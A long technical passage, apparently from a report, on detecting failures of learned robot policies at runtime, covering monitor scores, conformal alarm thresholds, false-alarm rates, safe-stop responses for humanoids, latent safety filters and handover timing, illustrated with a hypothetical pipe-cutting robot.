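Uncertainty was better than prediction error at identifying failures, classifying 95.1% of them correctly compared with 87.5%. The two were about equally accurate on normal runs, at 87.9% and 88.3%. The researchers suggest that a wide spread of predictions is a more dependable sign of trouble because a single prediction can be right by luck, even in a strange situation.

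These percentages are averages over repeated splits of very few recordings, with 9 failures and 7 normal runs in the evaluation set. A technician steered the robot remotely, so the test shows that the method can recognise a dropped cable but not how well it detects the mistakes of a trained policy. Like other measures of unfamiliarity, the method may react to harmless changes such as a new background colour.

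A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and outputs text, can judge whether the robot is making progress, which none of these scores measures directly. Agia and colleagues' full monitor, Sentinel, runs STAC alongside a VLM. The VLM receives a video of the attempt so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and answers either "ok" or "failure". It needs the video because a single image of a half-closed box could come from a good attempt or a stalled one. With single images, GPT-4o classed every attempt as a failure.

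Each of Sentinel's two parts catches failures the other misses. In 20 attempts to push a real chair into place, 10 of which failed, STAC caught 8 of the failures and the VLM caught 9. Together they caught all 10, with one false alarm. In the simulated tasks where the policy tended to be consistently wrong, adding the VLM raised the share of failures caught from 44% to 93% and the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

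VLMs are slow, however. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to reply, so it could detect that the pipe robot had stalled but was too slow to catch a pipe slipping. Park and colleagues ran a smaller VLM on their own graphics card, and it still took 2.3 seconds per step, while Hide-and-Seek took a thousandth of a second. The smaller VLM was also less accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 71% compared with 84% for Hide-and-Seek. Current VLMs would probably be more accurate than either of these models, but a monitor would still need a faster detector alongside them to catch fast failures.

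### Whether a monitor needs examples of failure

SAFE, Hide-and-Seek and MIND learn from both successful and failed rollouts, while FAIL-Detect, FIPER, Sentinel and the world-model monitor work without failed rollouts. The papers differ on which approach suits a robot at work.

The argument against training a monitor on failures is that nobody can collect every kind. Xu and colleagues show six ways a single policy failed to put a square on a peg: the square slipped out early or late, landed at three different tilts, or never left the table. A monitor trained only on slips might miss the tilts. Römer and colleagues add that producing failures on purpose can endanger the robot and its surroundings. In the pipe room, a team could stage dropped pipes in a clean mock-up, but it could not safely stage the arm hitting a worker.

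*SAFE* argues that a monitor which treats everything new as a failure is of little use for a VLA, which is meant to handle new objects and instructions. If the team gives the robot a new kind of pipe, a monitor trained only on successes may raise an alarm on every job until someone collects enough successes to reset it, and workers would soon ignore the alarms.

The published comparisons favour monitors trained on failures, but not conclusively. Both *SAFE* and Park and colleagues also gave failed rollouts to their versions of logpZO and random network distillation, so those tests show that a classifier used failures better than an adapted novelty score did, but not how much the failures themselves helped. STAC and the other sampling methods, which needed no failed rollouts to compute their scores, beat SAFE in two of its four simulated comparisons and mostly lost to Hide-and-Seek.

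An unseen task can still produce a familiar failure. A robot that has never picked up a cup may miss it in the same way it used to miss a bowl. MIND's test with stacked cups is a rare test of unfamiliar failures. The monitor raised an alarm all six times the robot went wrong at the second cup. It missed all four failures at the first cup because those attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned to recognise.

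For the pipe robot, the team should probably start with a success-only monitor and add one trained on failures as they accumulate. Three failures in sixty trial jobs are far too few to train SAFE, which had 30 failures for each real task. Even together, the two monitors could miss harmful contact, because success in all these studies means completing the task. If the arm brushes against a worker and then puts the pipe in the right container, the rollout counts as a success. A success-only monitor would learn that such contact is normal, and a monitor trained on failures would learn to give it a low failure score. The team should therefore remove harmful "successes" from the data and use separate sensors to detect people.

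### Which monitors predict and which only detect

Several of these papers use "prediction" loosely. FIPER's predictions are forecasts, made before the time limit, of how an attempt will end. Römer and colleagues timed its alarms from the start of each attempt, and on average they came 30% of the way to the time limit. That is early in the attempt, but we can't calculate how much warning the alarms gave without knowing when each failure began. For example, if a pipe slips 20% of the way to the limit, an alarm at 30% comes after the slip.

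| Monitor | Learns from failed rollouts | Predicts or detects |
|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | No | Detects; alarms often coincide with a visible slip or a failed fold |
| Sentinel | No | Detects, as its developers acknowledge |
| FIPER | No | Aims to predict; lead time before the failure is unknown |
| World-model monitor | No | Detects; in one example, uncertainty rose before the cable fell |
| SAFE | Yes | Mostly detects; some alarms may come before the failure |
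| Hide-and-Seek | Yes | Detects, close to the moment the failure begins |
| MIND | Yes | Detects; most alarms come after the failure begins |

MIND has the clearest measurements of alarm timing. In simulation with π₀.₅, its alarms came a median of 10 steps after the failure began, and with OpenVLA only 7–21% of the alarms from its combined version came before that point. On the real stove task, the alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the robot, but the operator typically stopped it about two seconds after things went wrong, so the alarm and the failure came at roughly the same time.

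The world model's early warning is promising, but the evidence comes from one recording. The model's uncertainty rose sharply while the gripper still held the cable, because the cable was already plugged in and the robot was tugging at it. Uncertainty had also risen during three earlier grabs that the operator cut short, none of which was a failure.

How much a late alarm matters depends on what the failure leads to. An alarm at the moment a pipe slips comes too late to protect a worker's foot. But if the gripper has closed on nothing and the robot is about to start cutting, an alarm still leaves time to stop the blade.

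## Setting the alarm threshold and checking that the alarm is useful

Someone has to choose the score at which a monitor sounds the alarm. A higher threshold means fewer unnecessary stops but more missed failures. Conformal prediction sets the threshold using only successful rollouts and limits the false alarm rate, but that limit depends on assumptions that often don't hold in real work.

### From successful rollouts to a threshold

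The team first runs the robot until it has N successful rollouts and records the monitor's score throughout each one. It then keeps only the highest score from each rollout, because a single moment above the threshold is enough to raise an alarm. Finally, it sorts these N peaks from lowest to highest, picks a target false alarm rate α, and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest peak, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

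Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this for a surgical robot in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, with 19 successful rollouts per task and a target of 5%. That gives k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks.

If a new successful rollout comes from the same conditions as the 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest peak, so the new one has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the rest. With fewer than 19 rollouts, no threshold based on their peaks can guarantee a false alarm rate of 5% or less. With ten, even a threshold set at the highest peak allows a rate of 1 in 11, or about 9%.

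The rollouts used to set the threshold should not be the ones used to train the monitor. A network usually gives lower scores to rollouts it was trained on, which makes the threshold too low for new ones. Römer and colleagues used the same rollouts for both purposes in FIPER, and acknowledge that their guarantee strictly requires separate ones. Of the pipe robot's 60 trial jobs, 57 succeeded. If the team trains its monitor on 38 of those successes, it has 19 left to set the threshold, just enough for a 5% target.

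### What the guarantee covers

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 rollouts that the team might have collected, and the actual false alarm rate for its own set may be higher. The rate exceeds 10% if all 19 peaks fall among the lowest 90% of those the robot would produce in the long run, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. With 59 rollouts and the threshold at the highest peak, the team could be 95% sure that the actual rate is below 5%, but the higher threshold would miss more failures.

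Results from the surgical robot show how much the false-alarm rate can vary. In the July 2026 version of their study, Huang and colleagues tested eight monitors (four ways of computing the score, with each of two cameras) on four tasks, with 20 new successes per task. The monitors raised 22 false alarms in 640 checks, or 3.4%, which is within the target. But one monitor flagged 6 of the 20 successes on one task. A result that bad would occur by chance about 1% of the time for any one monitor and task, and the study had 32 such combinations, so the cause may have been an unlucky set of 19 successes used to set the threshold.

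The guarantee doesn't limit misses, because the calculation uses no failed rollouts. A monitor that gave every rollout a random score would meet the 5% target and catch about 5% of failures. The eight surgical monitors had the same target and calibration rollouts, yet they caught from 17% to 97% of 320 failures. The best one used the robot's wrist camera to check whether the scene changed as expected from the commanded movements. It caught 309 failures and raised one false alarm in 80 successes.

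If either of two monitors can raise the alarm, their false alarm rates can add up, so giving each a 5% target guarantees only that the combined rate stays within 10%. To keep the combined rate within 5%, the team could give each monitor a 2.5% target, which takes at least 39 calibration rollouts. FIPER avoids this problem by raising the alarm only when both of its scores are high.

### Thresholds that change during a job

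Scores rise and fall during normal work. The pipe robot's score might rise whenever the gripper approaches a pipe and fall while the arm carries it. A constant threshold has to be above the normal peaks at the grip, so a moderate rise during the carry would not trigger the alarm, even if no such rise had ever occurred in a successful job.

A threshold that follows the usual course of the score can catch this. In the version that Römer and colleagues describe, the team splits its calibration rollouts into two groups. The average score of one group at each moment t gives a curve, μ(t). For each rollout in the other group, the team finds the greatest distance between its score and that curve, divided by a chosen width s(t) that can vary over the job. It then picks a high quantile q of these distances, and the threshold is

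γ(t) = μ(t) + q × s(t)

This keeps the guarantee, because each rollout in the other group still contributes a single number. But only the rollouts in that group count towards N, so splitting 19 rollouts into 10 and 9 would leave a guarantee of 10% at best.

A tempting shortcut is to set the threshold separately for each moment, for example at the average plus two standard deviations. The monitor then gets a new chance of a false alarm at every moment. If a job had 20 independent moments with a 5% chance at each, 64% of successful jobs would raise an alarm. Scores at neighbouring moments are related, so the real figure would be lower, but there is no guaranteed limit. FIPER's best overall result came from a threshold of this kind:

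| Threshold used in FIPER | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average time of alarm, as a share of the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, with a guarantee | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Changing over time, with a guarantee | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Set separately for each moment, no guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |

Even the two thresholds with guarantees flagged a larger share of successes than their targets of 1% to 10% allowed. Römer and colleagues attribute this to their test conditions, which deliberately included unfamiliar blocks, ropes and chair positions. The guarantee applies only to familiar conditions.

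A threshold that changes over time also relies on every job following the same timetable. If the pipe robot misses its first grip and succeeds on the second, every later step runs late, and normal scores may cross a threshold meant for a different stage of the job. Huang and colleagues kept a constant threshold for this reason. They suggest tying the threshold to the robot's progress instead of the clock, which seems sensible for any job that allows retries.

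### How many alarms are true

A supervisor who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the robot is really failing. That depends on how often the robot fails as well as on the monitor. If the failure rate is p, the monitor catches a share c of failures and it flags a share f of successes, then

share of alarms that are true = pc / [pc + (1 − p)f]

Suppose the pipe robot does 1,000 jobs and fails on 50 of them, and its monitor catches 80% of failures and flags 5% of successes. It raises 40 true alarms and about 48 false ones (5% of 950), so slightly fewer than half of the alarms are true. The absence of an alarm is more reliable, since only 10 of the roughly 912 jobs without one fail, or 1.1%, compared with 5% of all jobs.

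If the team improves the policy until it fails on only 0.5% of jobs, the same monitor raises 4 true alarms and about 50 false ones per 1,000 jobs, so only about 7% of alarms are true. Catching every failure would raise that share only to 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% of successful jobs would raise the share to 29%, but guaranteeing that rate takes at least 99 calibration rollouts.

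This problem usually doesn't show up in published tests because so many of the test runs fail. In the surgical study, 320 of the 400 test rollouts failed, and 309 of the best monitor's 310 alarms were true. If the monitor had the same detection and false-alarm rates on a robot that failed on 0.5% of jobs, only about 28% of its alarms would be true.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A 5% target is a convention, and a team can do better by comparing what a miss costs with what a needless stop costs. Suppose it has tested three thresholds for the pipe robot, which fails on 50 of every 1,000 jobs:

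| Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Misses per 1,000 jobs | Needless stops per 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 1% | 20 | 10 |
| Medium | 80% | 5% | 10 | 48 |
| Low | 90% | 15% | 5 | 143 |

Moving from the high threshold to the medium one prevents 10 misses but adds 38 needless stops, which is worthwhile if a miss is worse than about four needless stops. Moving from the medium threshold to the low one prevents 5 more misses but adds another 95 needless stops, so a miss would have to be worse than 19 needless stops. If the robot failed on only 0.5% of jobs, these break-even figures would rise to about 40 and 200, because the monitor would have far fewer failures to catch.

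In the pipe room, the better threshold depends mostly on how the supervisor deals with an alarm. If a glance at the cameras can clear a false alarm, the low threshold is probably better, because a needless stop takes only a minute or two, while after a miss someone may have to go in to free a jammed blade. But if every alarm requires someone to go in and look, a needless stop may expose people to as much radiation as a miss does, and the high threshold is better. Römer and colleagues draw a similar contrast between surgery, where an early warning may justify more false alarms, and logistics, where a misplaced object is often harmless but someone has to check every alarm.

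The calculation requires the share of failures caught at each threshold, and three failures in 60 trials are too few to estimate it. The team would have to stage more failures in its clean mock-up. It also shouldn't use this method to decide how much risk of injury to accept. Even the low threshold misses one failure in ten, which is far too many for a hazard whose protection must average less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours.

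### Weighing accuracy against lead time

Lowering the threshold usually also makes alarms come earlier, because a rising score reaches a lower threshold sooner. In the FIPER results, the threshold that flagged 35% of successes raised alarms about a third earlier than the guaranteed thresholds did.

Römer and colleagues combine accuracy and speed in one measure, timestep-wise accuracy. A caught failure counts as 1 − t/T instead of 1, where t is the time of the alarm and T is the time limit. The result is averaged with the share of successful rollouts in which the monitor raised no alarm. A monitor that flags every rollout immediately scores 0.5, as does one that never raises an alarm. FIPER scored 0.65. The measure is reasonable for comparing monitors on the same rollouts, but it counts time from the start of the job, as FIPER's alarm times do, rather than back from the failure.

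For a particular robot, it is more useful to work out how much warning the response needs and count only the alarms that give it. If the pipe robot's arm takes half a second to stop, an alarm 0.2 seconds before a pipe slips is too late to prevent it. Suppose only 25 of the 40 true alarms come early enough. The catch rate for preventing slips is then 50%, and the team should use that figure instead of 80% when it compares costs.

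### When conditions change

Calibration rollouts stop being representative when the robot encounters a new kind of pipe, its lens gets scratched or its policy is retrained. Scores from old successful runs are then a poor guide to what is normal, and the real false alarm rate is unknown.

One remedy is to include likely changes in the data used to train the monitor and set its threshold. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) extended SAFE, the monitor that reads a VLA's internal activations, in this way. They added rollouts with extra objects in the scene, reworded instructions or both. They then tested the monitor under larger changes, such as new objects, new tasks and different lighting on a real arm.

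Their main results use F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are true. The middle column of figures is for the original SAFE:

| Robot and VLA | Flagging every rollout | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, π₀ | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulated, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Real, π₀ | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Real, π₀-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

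SAFECAST did better than SAFE in all four settings, but on the real robot with π₀, an alarm on every rollout would have had a higher F1 score than either. This is partly because F1 depends on how common failures are. A score of 0.73 for flagging every rollout means about 58% of them failed. At a 5% failure rate, the same strategy would score about 0.10.

The missed failures are more worrying. The figures in the table are averages over false alarm targets from 10% to 90%, and hardly anyone would choose the higher ones. At a 10% target, F1 on the real robot with π₀ was 0.17 for SAFE and 0.30 for SAFECAST. With so many failures in the test, an F1 of 0.30 means that even SAFECAST probably caught fewer than a third of them. Using the altered rollouts for training but not for setting the threshold raised F1 to 0.45, probably because successes in altered scenes have higher failure scores and so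 push the threshold up.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also report ROC-AUC, which improved significantly in three of the four settings. They calculated it only over the targets they tested, so their values (0.38 for SAFECAST on the real robot with π₀) can't be compared with standard ROC-AUC values, where guessing scores 0.5. Adding many more kinds of change generally made the monitor worse, and the researchers say their method does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes. For the pipe robot, this suggests rehearsing only the few changes the team expects, such as corroded pipes and dimmer lamps.

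A small calibration set can make the threshold unreliable even when nothing has obviously changed. Ward and colleagues set and tested the threshold on 14 normal runs of their two-armed robot, which they split in half at random 32 times. Their best monitor averaged 87.9% accuracy on normal runs across these splits, close to the 85% they had aimed for, but the standard deviation was 17 percentage points. A team with only one of those splits could easily have got a much worse threshold. Ward and colleagues also warn that wear, sensor drift and changes in how operators behave can make the threshold wrong over time, so it may need resetting during long use.

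The team should therefore keep checking the false alarm rate after the robot starts work. Twelve false alarms in 100 successful jobs, for example, would be very unlikely if the true rate were still 5%. But if the robot stops at every alarm, nobody finds out whether the job would have succeeded. To find out, the team could temporarily have the monitor record its alarms without stopping the robot, at times when nobody is in the room and a failure would do little damage.

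### Judging a published monitor

A high accuracy figure in a paper may say little about how well the monitor would work elsewhere. Before relying on one, a team should check:

- Whether anyone labelled the moment each failure began, since nobody can calculate lead time without it. The researchers behind *SAFE* did label failure times by hand, but they compared them with the average alarm time, and an average can be early even when many individual alarms are late.
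- How many alarms came before the failure began, and how many would have done so anyway. A monitor that flags 5% of successes will also raise some early alarms on failed jobs by chance.
- How many failures the test included, and of how many kinds. The surgical study had ten rollouts for each kind of failure on the real robot. Catching all ten is consistent with a long-run catch rate as low as 69%.
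- Whether the tasks were new to the monitor. The two versions of SAFE had an average ROC-AUC of 81% and 82% on simulated tasks from their training, but 78% and 77% on unseen ones.
- Whether the successes in the test included changed conditions. If they all came from the same setting as the calibration rollouts, the false alarm rate applies only to that setting.
- How many successful rollouts set the threshold, and whether they were separate from the training data.
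- What share of the test rollouts failed. The team can put its own robot's failure rate into the formula above and see how many of its alarms would be true.

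## Deciding what the robot does after an alarm

The planned response to an alarm has to fit the time left, and the main choices make quite different demands:

| Response | Time | Space | Human attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Braking time | Stopping distance | Someone to approve the restart |
| Slow down | Very little | Room to carry on | None at first |
| Back away | A few seconds | A clear path behind | None at first |
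| Retry | Another full attempt | The object still within reach | None, unless the retry fails |
| Switch controller | Usually under a second | Whatever the new controller needs | None at first |
| Ask for help | Until someone answers | A position the robot can hold while it waits | A short answer |
| Hand over control | Until someone understands the situation and acts | The same | Full attention |

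A falling pipe lands in less than half a second, too fast for a supervisor to respond. The robot usually has to reach a safe state by itself, meaning one it can hold without endangering anyone, and involve people afterwards.

### Why stopping is not always safe

An arm bolted to a factory floor can often reach a safe state easily, because the red emergency button cuts the power and the arm halts. A Category 1 stop is gentler, keeping the motors powered while the machine slows down and only then cutting the power. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* lists this stop among the safety features of Digit, a two-legged robot for factories and warehouses.

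Even a smooth stop can leave a hazard, such as a half-cut pipe hanging overhead if the pipe robot stops in the middle of a cut. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) warns that stopping an action midway can create new risks, and recommends that engineers approve a way to exit each action in advance. Gill-Lakhowal also recommends that they then interrupt the robot at random moments and compare what it does with the plan.

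A humanoid needs power to stay upright. *Knowing Their Limits* (Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute, 2026) explains that cutting the power makes the robot collapse, possibly onto a person. Locking the joints doesn't prevent a fall either. *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a project description from the German university RPTU, compares a humanoid with braked joints to a standing pendulum, which topples over.

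An emergency stop for a humanoid therefore has to involve movement. A program called a fallback controller takes over from the policy and brings the robot to a stable standing pose. People can then attach a harness and switch the robot off. Moving to the standing pose can also be dangerous if the robot is holding something, is near people or is on a slippery floor.

*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics' new Digit 5 watches for people and moves out of the way, stops or lowers itself into a seated position. A seated robot doesn't fall as far if it loses power, but it needs to detect the person early enough and have room to sit down.

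### PRISM: learning when a humanoid can stop

Carnegie Mellon and the engineering company Siemens developed PRISM, a monitor that estimates whether a humanoid could stop safely from its current state. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define

V_stop(x) = the probability that the fallback controller, started in state x, reaches the standing pose within a time limit without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint going past its limit

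They tested it on a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, while the robot took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it across the room and put it down. They recorded the robot's states, placed a simulated copy of the robot in each one, ran the fallback controller and noted whether the simulated robot stopped safely. They then trained a neural network to predict the outcome from the state.

The researchers sampled states at even intervals from simulated runs of this task, and the stop failed from about 28% of them. In a typical failure, the legs stayed still and an arm hit something on its way to the standing pose. Stopping was riskiest while the robot was picking up the object or putting it down, when a worker is also likely to be nearby.

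PRISM retrains the network repeatedly and takes more samples from the parts of the task where the network predicts poorly. Trained on 7,339 sampled states, the network recognised 87.9% of unstoppable states in simulation, compared with 78.3% for a network trained on about as many evenly spaced states. PRISM's samples came from 54 runs and the others from 30, so part of the gain may come from the greater variety of runs. A network trained on evenly spaced states from 54 runs reached 89.2% but needed 12,564 states.

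PRISM recognised 94.1% of the unstoppable states but only 70.0% of the stoppable ones in five new runs of the real robot. The correct answers again came from simulated stops, so these figures don't measure how often the real robot would stay upright.

A stricter threshold catches more unstoppable states at the cost of more false warnings, as these simulated results show:

| Threshold | Unstoppable states recognised | Stoppable states recognised |
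|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Medium | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Lenient | 81.5% | 98.9% |

Sun and colleagues argue that a rate above 99% satisfies SIL 2, an industrial grade for safety functions. SIL 2 allows up to one failure in 100 demands for protection that rarely has to act, but it also requires evidence about the hardware, the software and how engineers developed them. A classification score in simulation provides none of this evidence. The score also depends on the floor. When the simulated floor had more grip than in training, the share of unstoppable states recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot tripped where its feet would otherwise have slid a little.

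A robot that can't stop safely when it receives a stop command needs a fallback. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a robot that attempts the stop only if two separate estimates agree that it is feasible. Otherwise, its motors resist the fall to soften it. A softened fall can still injure someone, so it would be better to act while a safe stop is still possible. PRISM could trigger such an early stop, but it currently only alerts a human operator.

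### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each movement the policy outputs and replaces any that would bring the robot too close to a state from which harm is unavoidable. Reachability analysis calculates which states those are.

Suppose the pipe robot is driving at v metres per second towards a worker who is standing d metres away, and its brakes can slow it by a metres per second every second. It needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so if it brakes now, the remaining gap will be

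V = d − v²/(2a)

If V is negative, the robot will hit the worker whatever it does, even though they may still be metres apart.

With v = 1 and a = 0.5, the robot needs 1 metre to stop. Suppose the worker is 1.3 metres away. Every tenth of a second, the filter checks that V will still be above 0.1 metres after the next movement. If the policy proposes to keep the same speed, V will be 0.2, so the filter allows it. If the policy proposes to accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared, V will be just under 0.1, so the filter brakes instead. The margin needs to be larger if the worker might walk towards the robot, as discussed under separation distances.

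The general version replaces the distance d with a margin ℓ(x), which is negative if state x is already harmful. V(x) is then the lowest margin the robot will reach if it does its best from now on:

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over actions of V(x′) }

where x′ is the state that follows an action. The filter allows the policy's action if V(x′) > δ, a small safety margin, and otherwise uses the fallback.

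Distance and speed are easy to measure, but no simple formula gives how close a bag is to spilling. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, 2025) therefore runs the calculation inside a world model, which compresses camera images into a representation z. A classifier learns which values of z mean failure, and V is learned from the world model's predictions. To prevent a spill, the resulting filter could override either a trained policy or a person steering the arm.

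### When the representation is wrong

Such a filter can't respond to a danger that its representation leaves out. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. It failed in 17 of 20 trials with only an ordinary camera, which can't show temperature, but succeeded every time with a thermal camera as well.

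A camera may also show a failure only once it is too late. In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle full of rice. Using only the camera, the world model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, it made that mistake once. The pipe robot would have the same problem with a pipe that might contain water.

Kim and colleagues found that training with the extra sensor can help even if the robot later has only an ordinary camera, though the filter becomes more cautious. The training can't recover information that doesn't show up in the camera images at all.

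A model can lose information about a visible danger when it compresses an image. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) steered a simulated ball through a maze with a block in it, using braking as the fallback. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. A filter that used the planner's representation made the same decision for both scenes in every pair.

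This filter still met the 2% target set by conformal prediction, accepting 1.8% of all dangerous pushes. But it accepted 15.3% of the dangerous pushes in which the block was the source of the danger. A filter in the pipe room could similarly meet its overall target by handling pipes and walls well, yet often fail to protect a worker. The team should measure misses separately for each serious hazard.

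A separate encoder, trained only to recognise danger, reduced the 15.3% to 2.9%. With this encoder, the filter also blocked 16% of safe pushes, down from 30%, and the ball reached its goal in 72% of the runs where the goal was reachable, up from 39%. The results come from one simulated maze, but they suggest that a more accurate filter can be safer and less obstructive.

World models can also make bad predictions about situations that were rare in their training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show a world model predicting that a car driven into an unfamiliar danger zone would reappear somewhere safe. They train several predictors and treat an action as unsafe if the predictors disagree too much about its result. A simulated robot arm pulling the middle block from a stack failed in 41% of attempts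 without a safety filter, 30% with an ordinary one and 20% with this one. The share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%.

But the predictors can also agree and all be wrong. In a test from *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training, and the predictors kept agreeing until it crashed. By the braking formula, a robot moving 1.5 times as fast needs 2.25 times the distance to stop, so an error like this can quickly use up a safety margin.

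Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction ẑ with what the robot then observes. The larger the recent errors, the wider the radius q of states their filter considers, and it acts on the worst of them:

V̄ = the lowest V(z) among all z within distance q of ẑ

The method was tested on a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images were delayed, it rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best of the other filters. It offers no formal safety guarantee. Apart from its cautious start, it can react only after a prediction has gone wrong, so a sudden first error could still cause an accident.

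### Retrying or switching to another policy

If nobody is in danger, the robot may still be able to complete its task. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) describes earlier systems that return to a previous point and replan, back up and try again, or sample a new movement from the same policy. A retry with the same policy may fail for the same reason as the first attempt.

AEGIS switches to a larger policy when the first policy's internal activations suggest a problem. On simulated tabletop tasks, the first policy, a VLA with 450 million parameters, failed in 646 of 700 attempts. Switching to a separate policy with 4.14 billion parameters rescued 10.1% of those failures. Using the larger policy for about the same share of the time rescued 4.6% when the switches were not based on the warnings and 5.1% when they were timed at random, so the timing of the switches mattered.

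Nine out of ten failures remained, and the small policy succeeded so rarely that the experiment was a poor test of the harm done by needless switches. Chen cites evidence that this harm can be large. In work on language models, an accurate failure predictor lowered the success rate by 26 percentage points because the interventions disrupted attempts that would have succeeded.

At the medium threshold, the pipe robot's monitor raises 40 true alarms and about 48 false ones per 1,000 jobs. If the robot's response to an alarm rescues 10% of the failing jobs and spoils 10% of the good ones, it saves four jobs and loses about five. The team should therefore test the response on jobs that are going well before letting the robot intervene by itself.

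### Asking for help

Asking a person makes sense when the robot can wait safely and the person has information the robot lacks. *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early method for deciding when to ask. A language model generates several possible next steps and assigns each a probability. The robot discards those below a cutoff, and if more than one remains, it asks a person to choose.

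Suppose a robot is told to "put the pipe in the container" and there are two containers in the room. The model gives them probabilities of 0.48 and 0.45. Both are above the cutoff of 0.3, so the robot asks which one to use. Conformal prediction sets the cutoff from past instructions with known answers, so that the options above it include a correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. That rate applies only to the choice of step, and the robot may still drop the pipe on the way to the right container.

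*INSIGHT* (2025) extends the idea to the movements of a VLA. Some VLAs output their movements in small units called tokens. The method tracks how uncertain the model is about each token, and a second network is used to decide from the pattern over time whether to ask for help. Training on detailed labels produced the most reliable requests for help. Coarser labels were a practical substitute. Conformal prediction was less suited to movements that unfold over time.

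Even a well-timed request for help may not prevent the task from failing. Chen notes that neither *INSIGHT* nor similar work on failure alarms measures how many failing tasks end in success because of the warning. There is therefore still little evidence that asking for help improves a VLA's results. A person may do much better than the larger policy in AEGIS, but only if they can see the problem and have a way to fix it.

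Requests also take the supervisor's time. If each of the 88 alarms per 1,000 jobs takes two minutes, that adds up to about three hours. One supervisor could probably manage that for a single robot, but with ten robots, some requests would have to wait. Each robot then needs a position it can hold for as long as the wait might last.

### Handing over control

A handover takes longer than answering a question, because the person has to work out what is happening before they can steer. The alarm needs to come early enough to cover every step:

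lead time > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to take control + time for the manoeuvre

A person who is busy, as the dozer's supervisor was at the Wilpinjong mine, can take a long time to notice an alarm. Understanding the situation may take even longer through cameras with a restricted view. Two seconds of warning may be enough to press a stop button, but hardly enough to take control in an unfamiliar situation and steer the arm out of it.

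The team should measure handover times with its own supervisors and cameras by triggering practice handovers at random during ordinary work. It should plan for slow responses, because if the lead time only matches the average, many handovers will come too late.

### What to do about the frozen arm

Suppose the pipe robot is halfway through a cut when its shoulder motor begins to overheat. The alarm comes 60 seconds before the motor shuts down and the arm freezes. Finishing the cut and lowering the piece to the floor would take 35 seconds. In practice runs, the supervisor needed up to 40 seconds to notice an alarm, find the right camera view, decide what to do and take control.

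A handover would therefore take 75 seconds, and the arm would freeze with the pipe still overhead, as it would after an immediate stop. The better plan is for the robot to immediately alert the supervisor and start finishing the cut, so that the supervisor can still stop it. The team has to approve this plan in advance and confirm that the motor can take the load for another 35 seconds.

What the robot should do after an alarm depends on the cause. If the blade has jammed, the robot can't finish the cut, so it should stop the blade and keep its grip on the pipe. If the alarm concerns the policy's own movements, the policy shouldn't finish the job. A simple hand-written program could take over if it can locate the pipe reliably, and otherwise the arm should hold still. If a person comes within reach, the robot should stop the blade and the arm immediately, even if that leaves a pipe hanging.

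If the arm freezes, the supervisor should first try to solve the problem from outside. An overheated motor may work again once it has cooled, which could save someone from going in. As after any other stop, though, the arm must not restart by itself.

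## Limiting harm when no warning comes

Even at its most sensitive setting, the pipe robot's monitor misses 1 failure in 10, so the workers also need protection that works when no alarm sounds. Engineers can keep people away from the robot, stop it when someone comes too close, or make it slow and light enough that a collision does little harm. They can do any of this without knowing how the robot will fail.

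### Fences, doors and stop functions

*Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* considers three layouts for a robot that fastens collars to aircraft fuselages: a fenced cell, a shared space with fixed sensors, and a robot whose safety zone moves with it. The fenced cell is the simplest, but people still have to enter it. Most of the deaths in Layne's study happened during maintenance, so the cell needs a switch that stops the robot when someone opens the gate.

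Such an automatic stop is called a protective stop, while an emergency stop depends on someone pressing a button. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the current international standard sets a default reliability of level d for a protective stop and level c for an emergency stop. Using a risk graph, the team found that the risk of the arm moving towards an undetected worker required level e. Level d allows up to ten times as many dangerous failures as level e, so the team could not accept the default.

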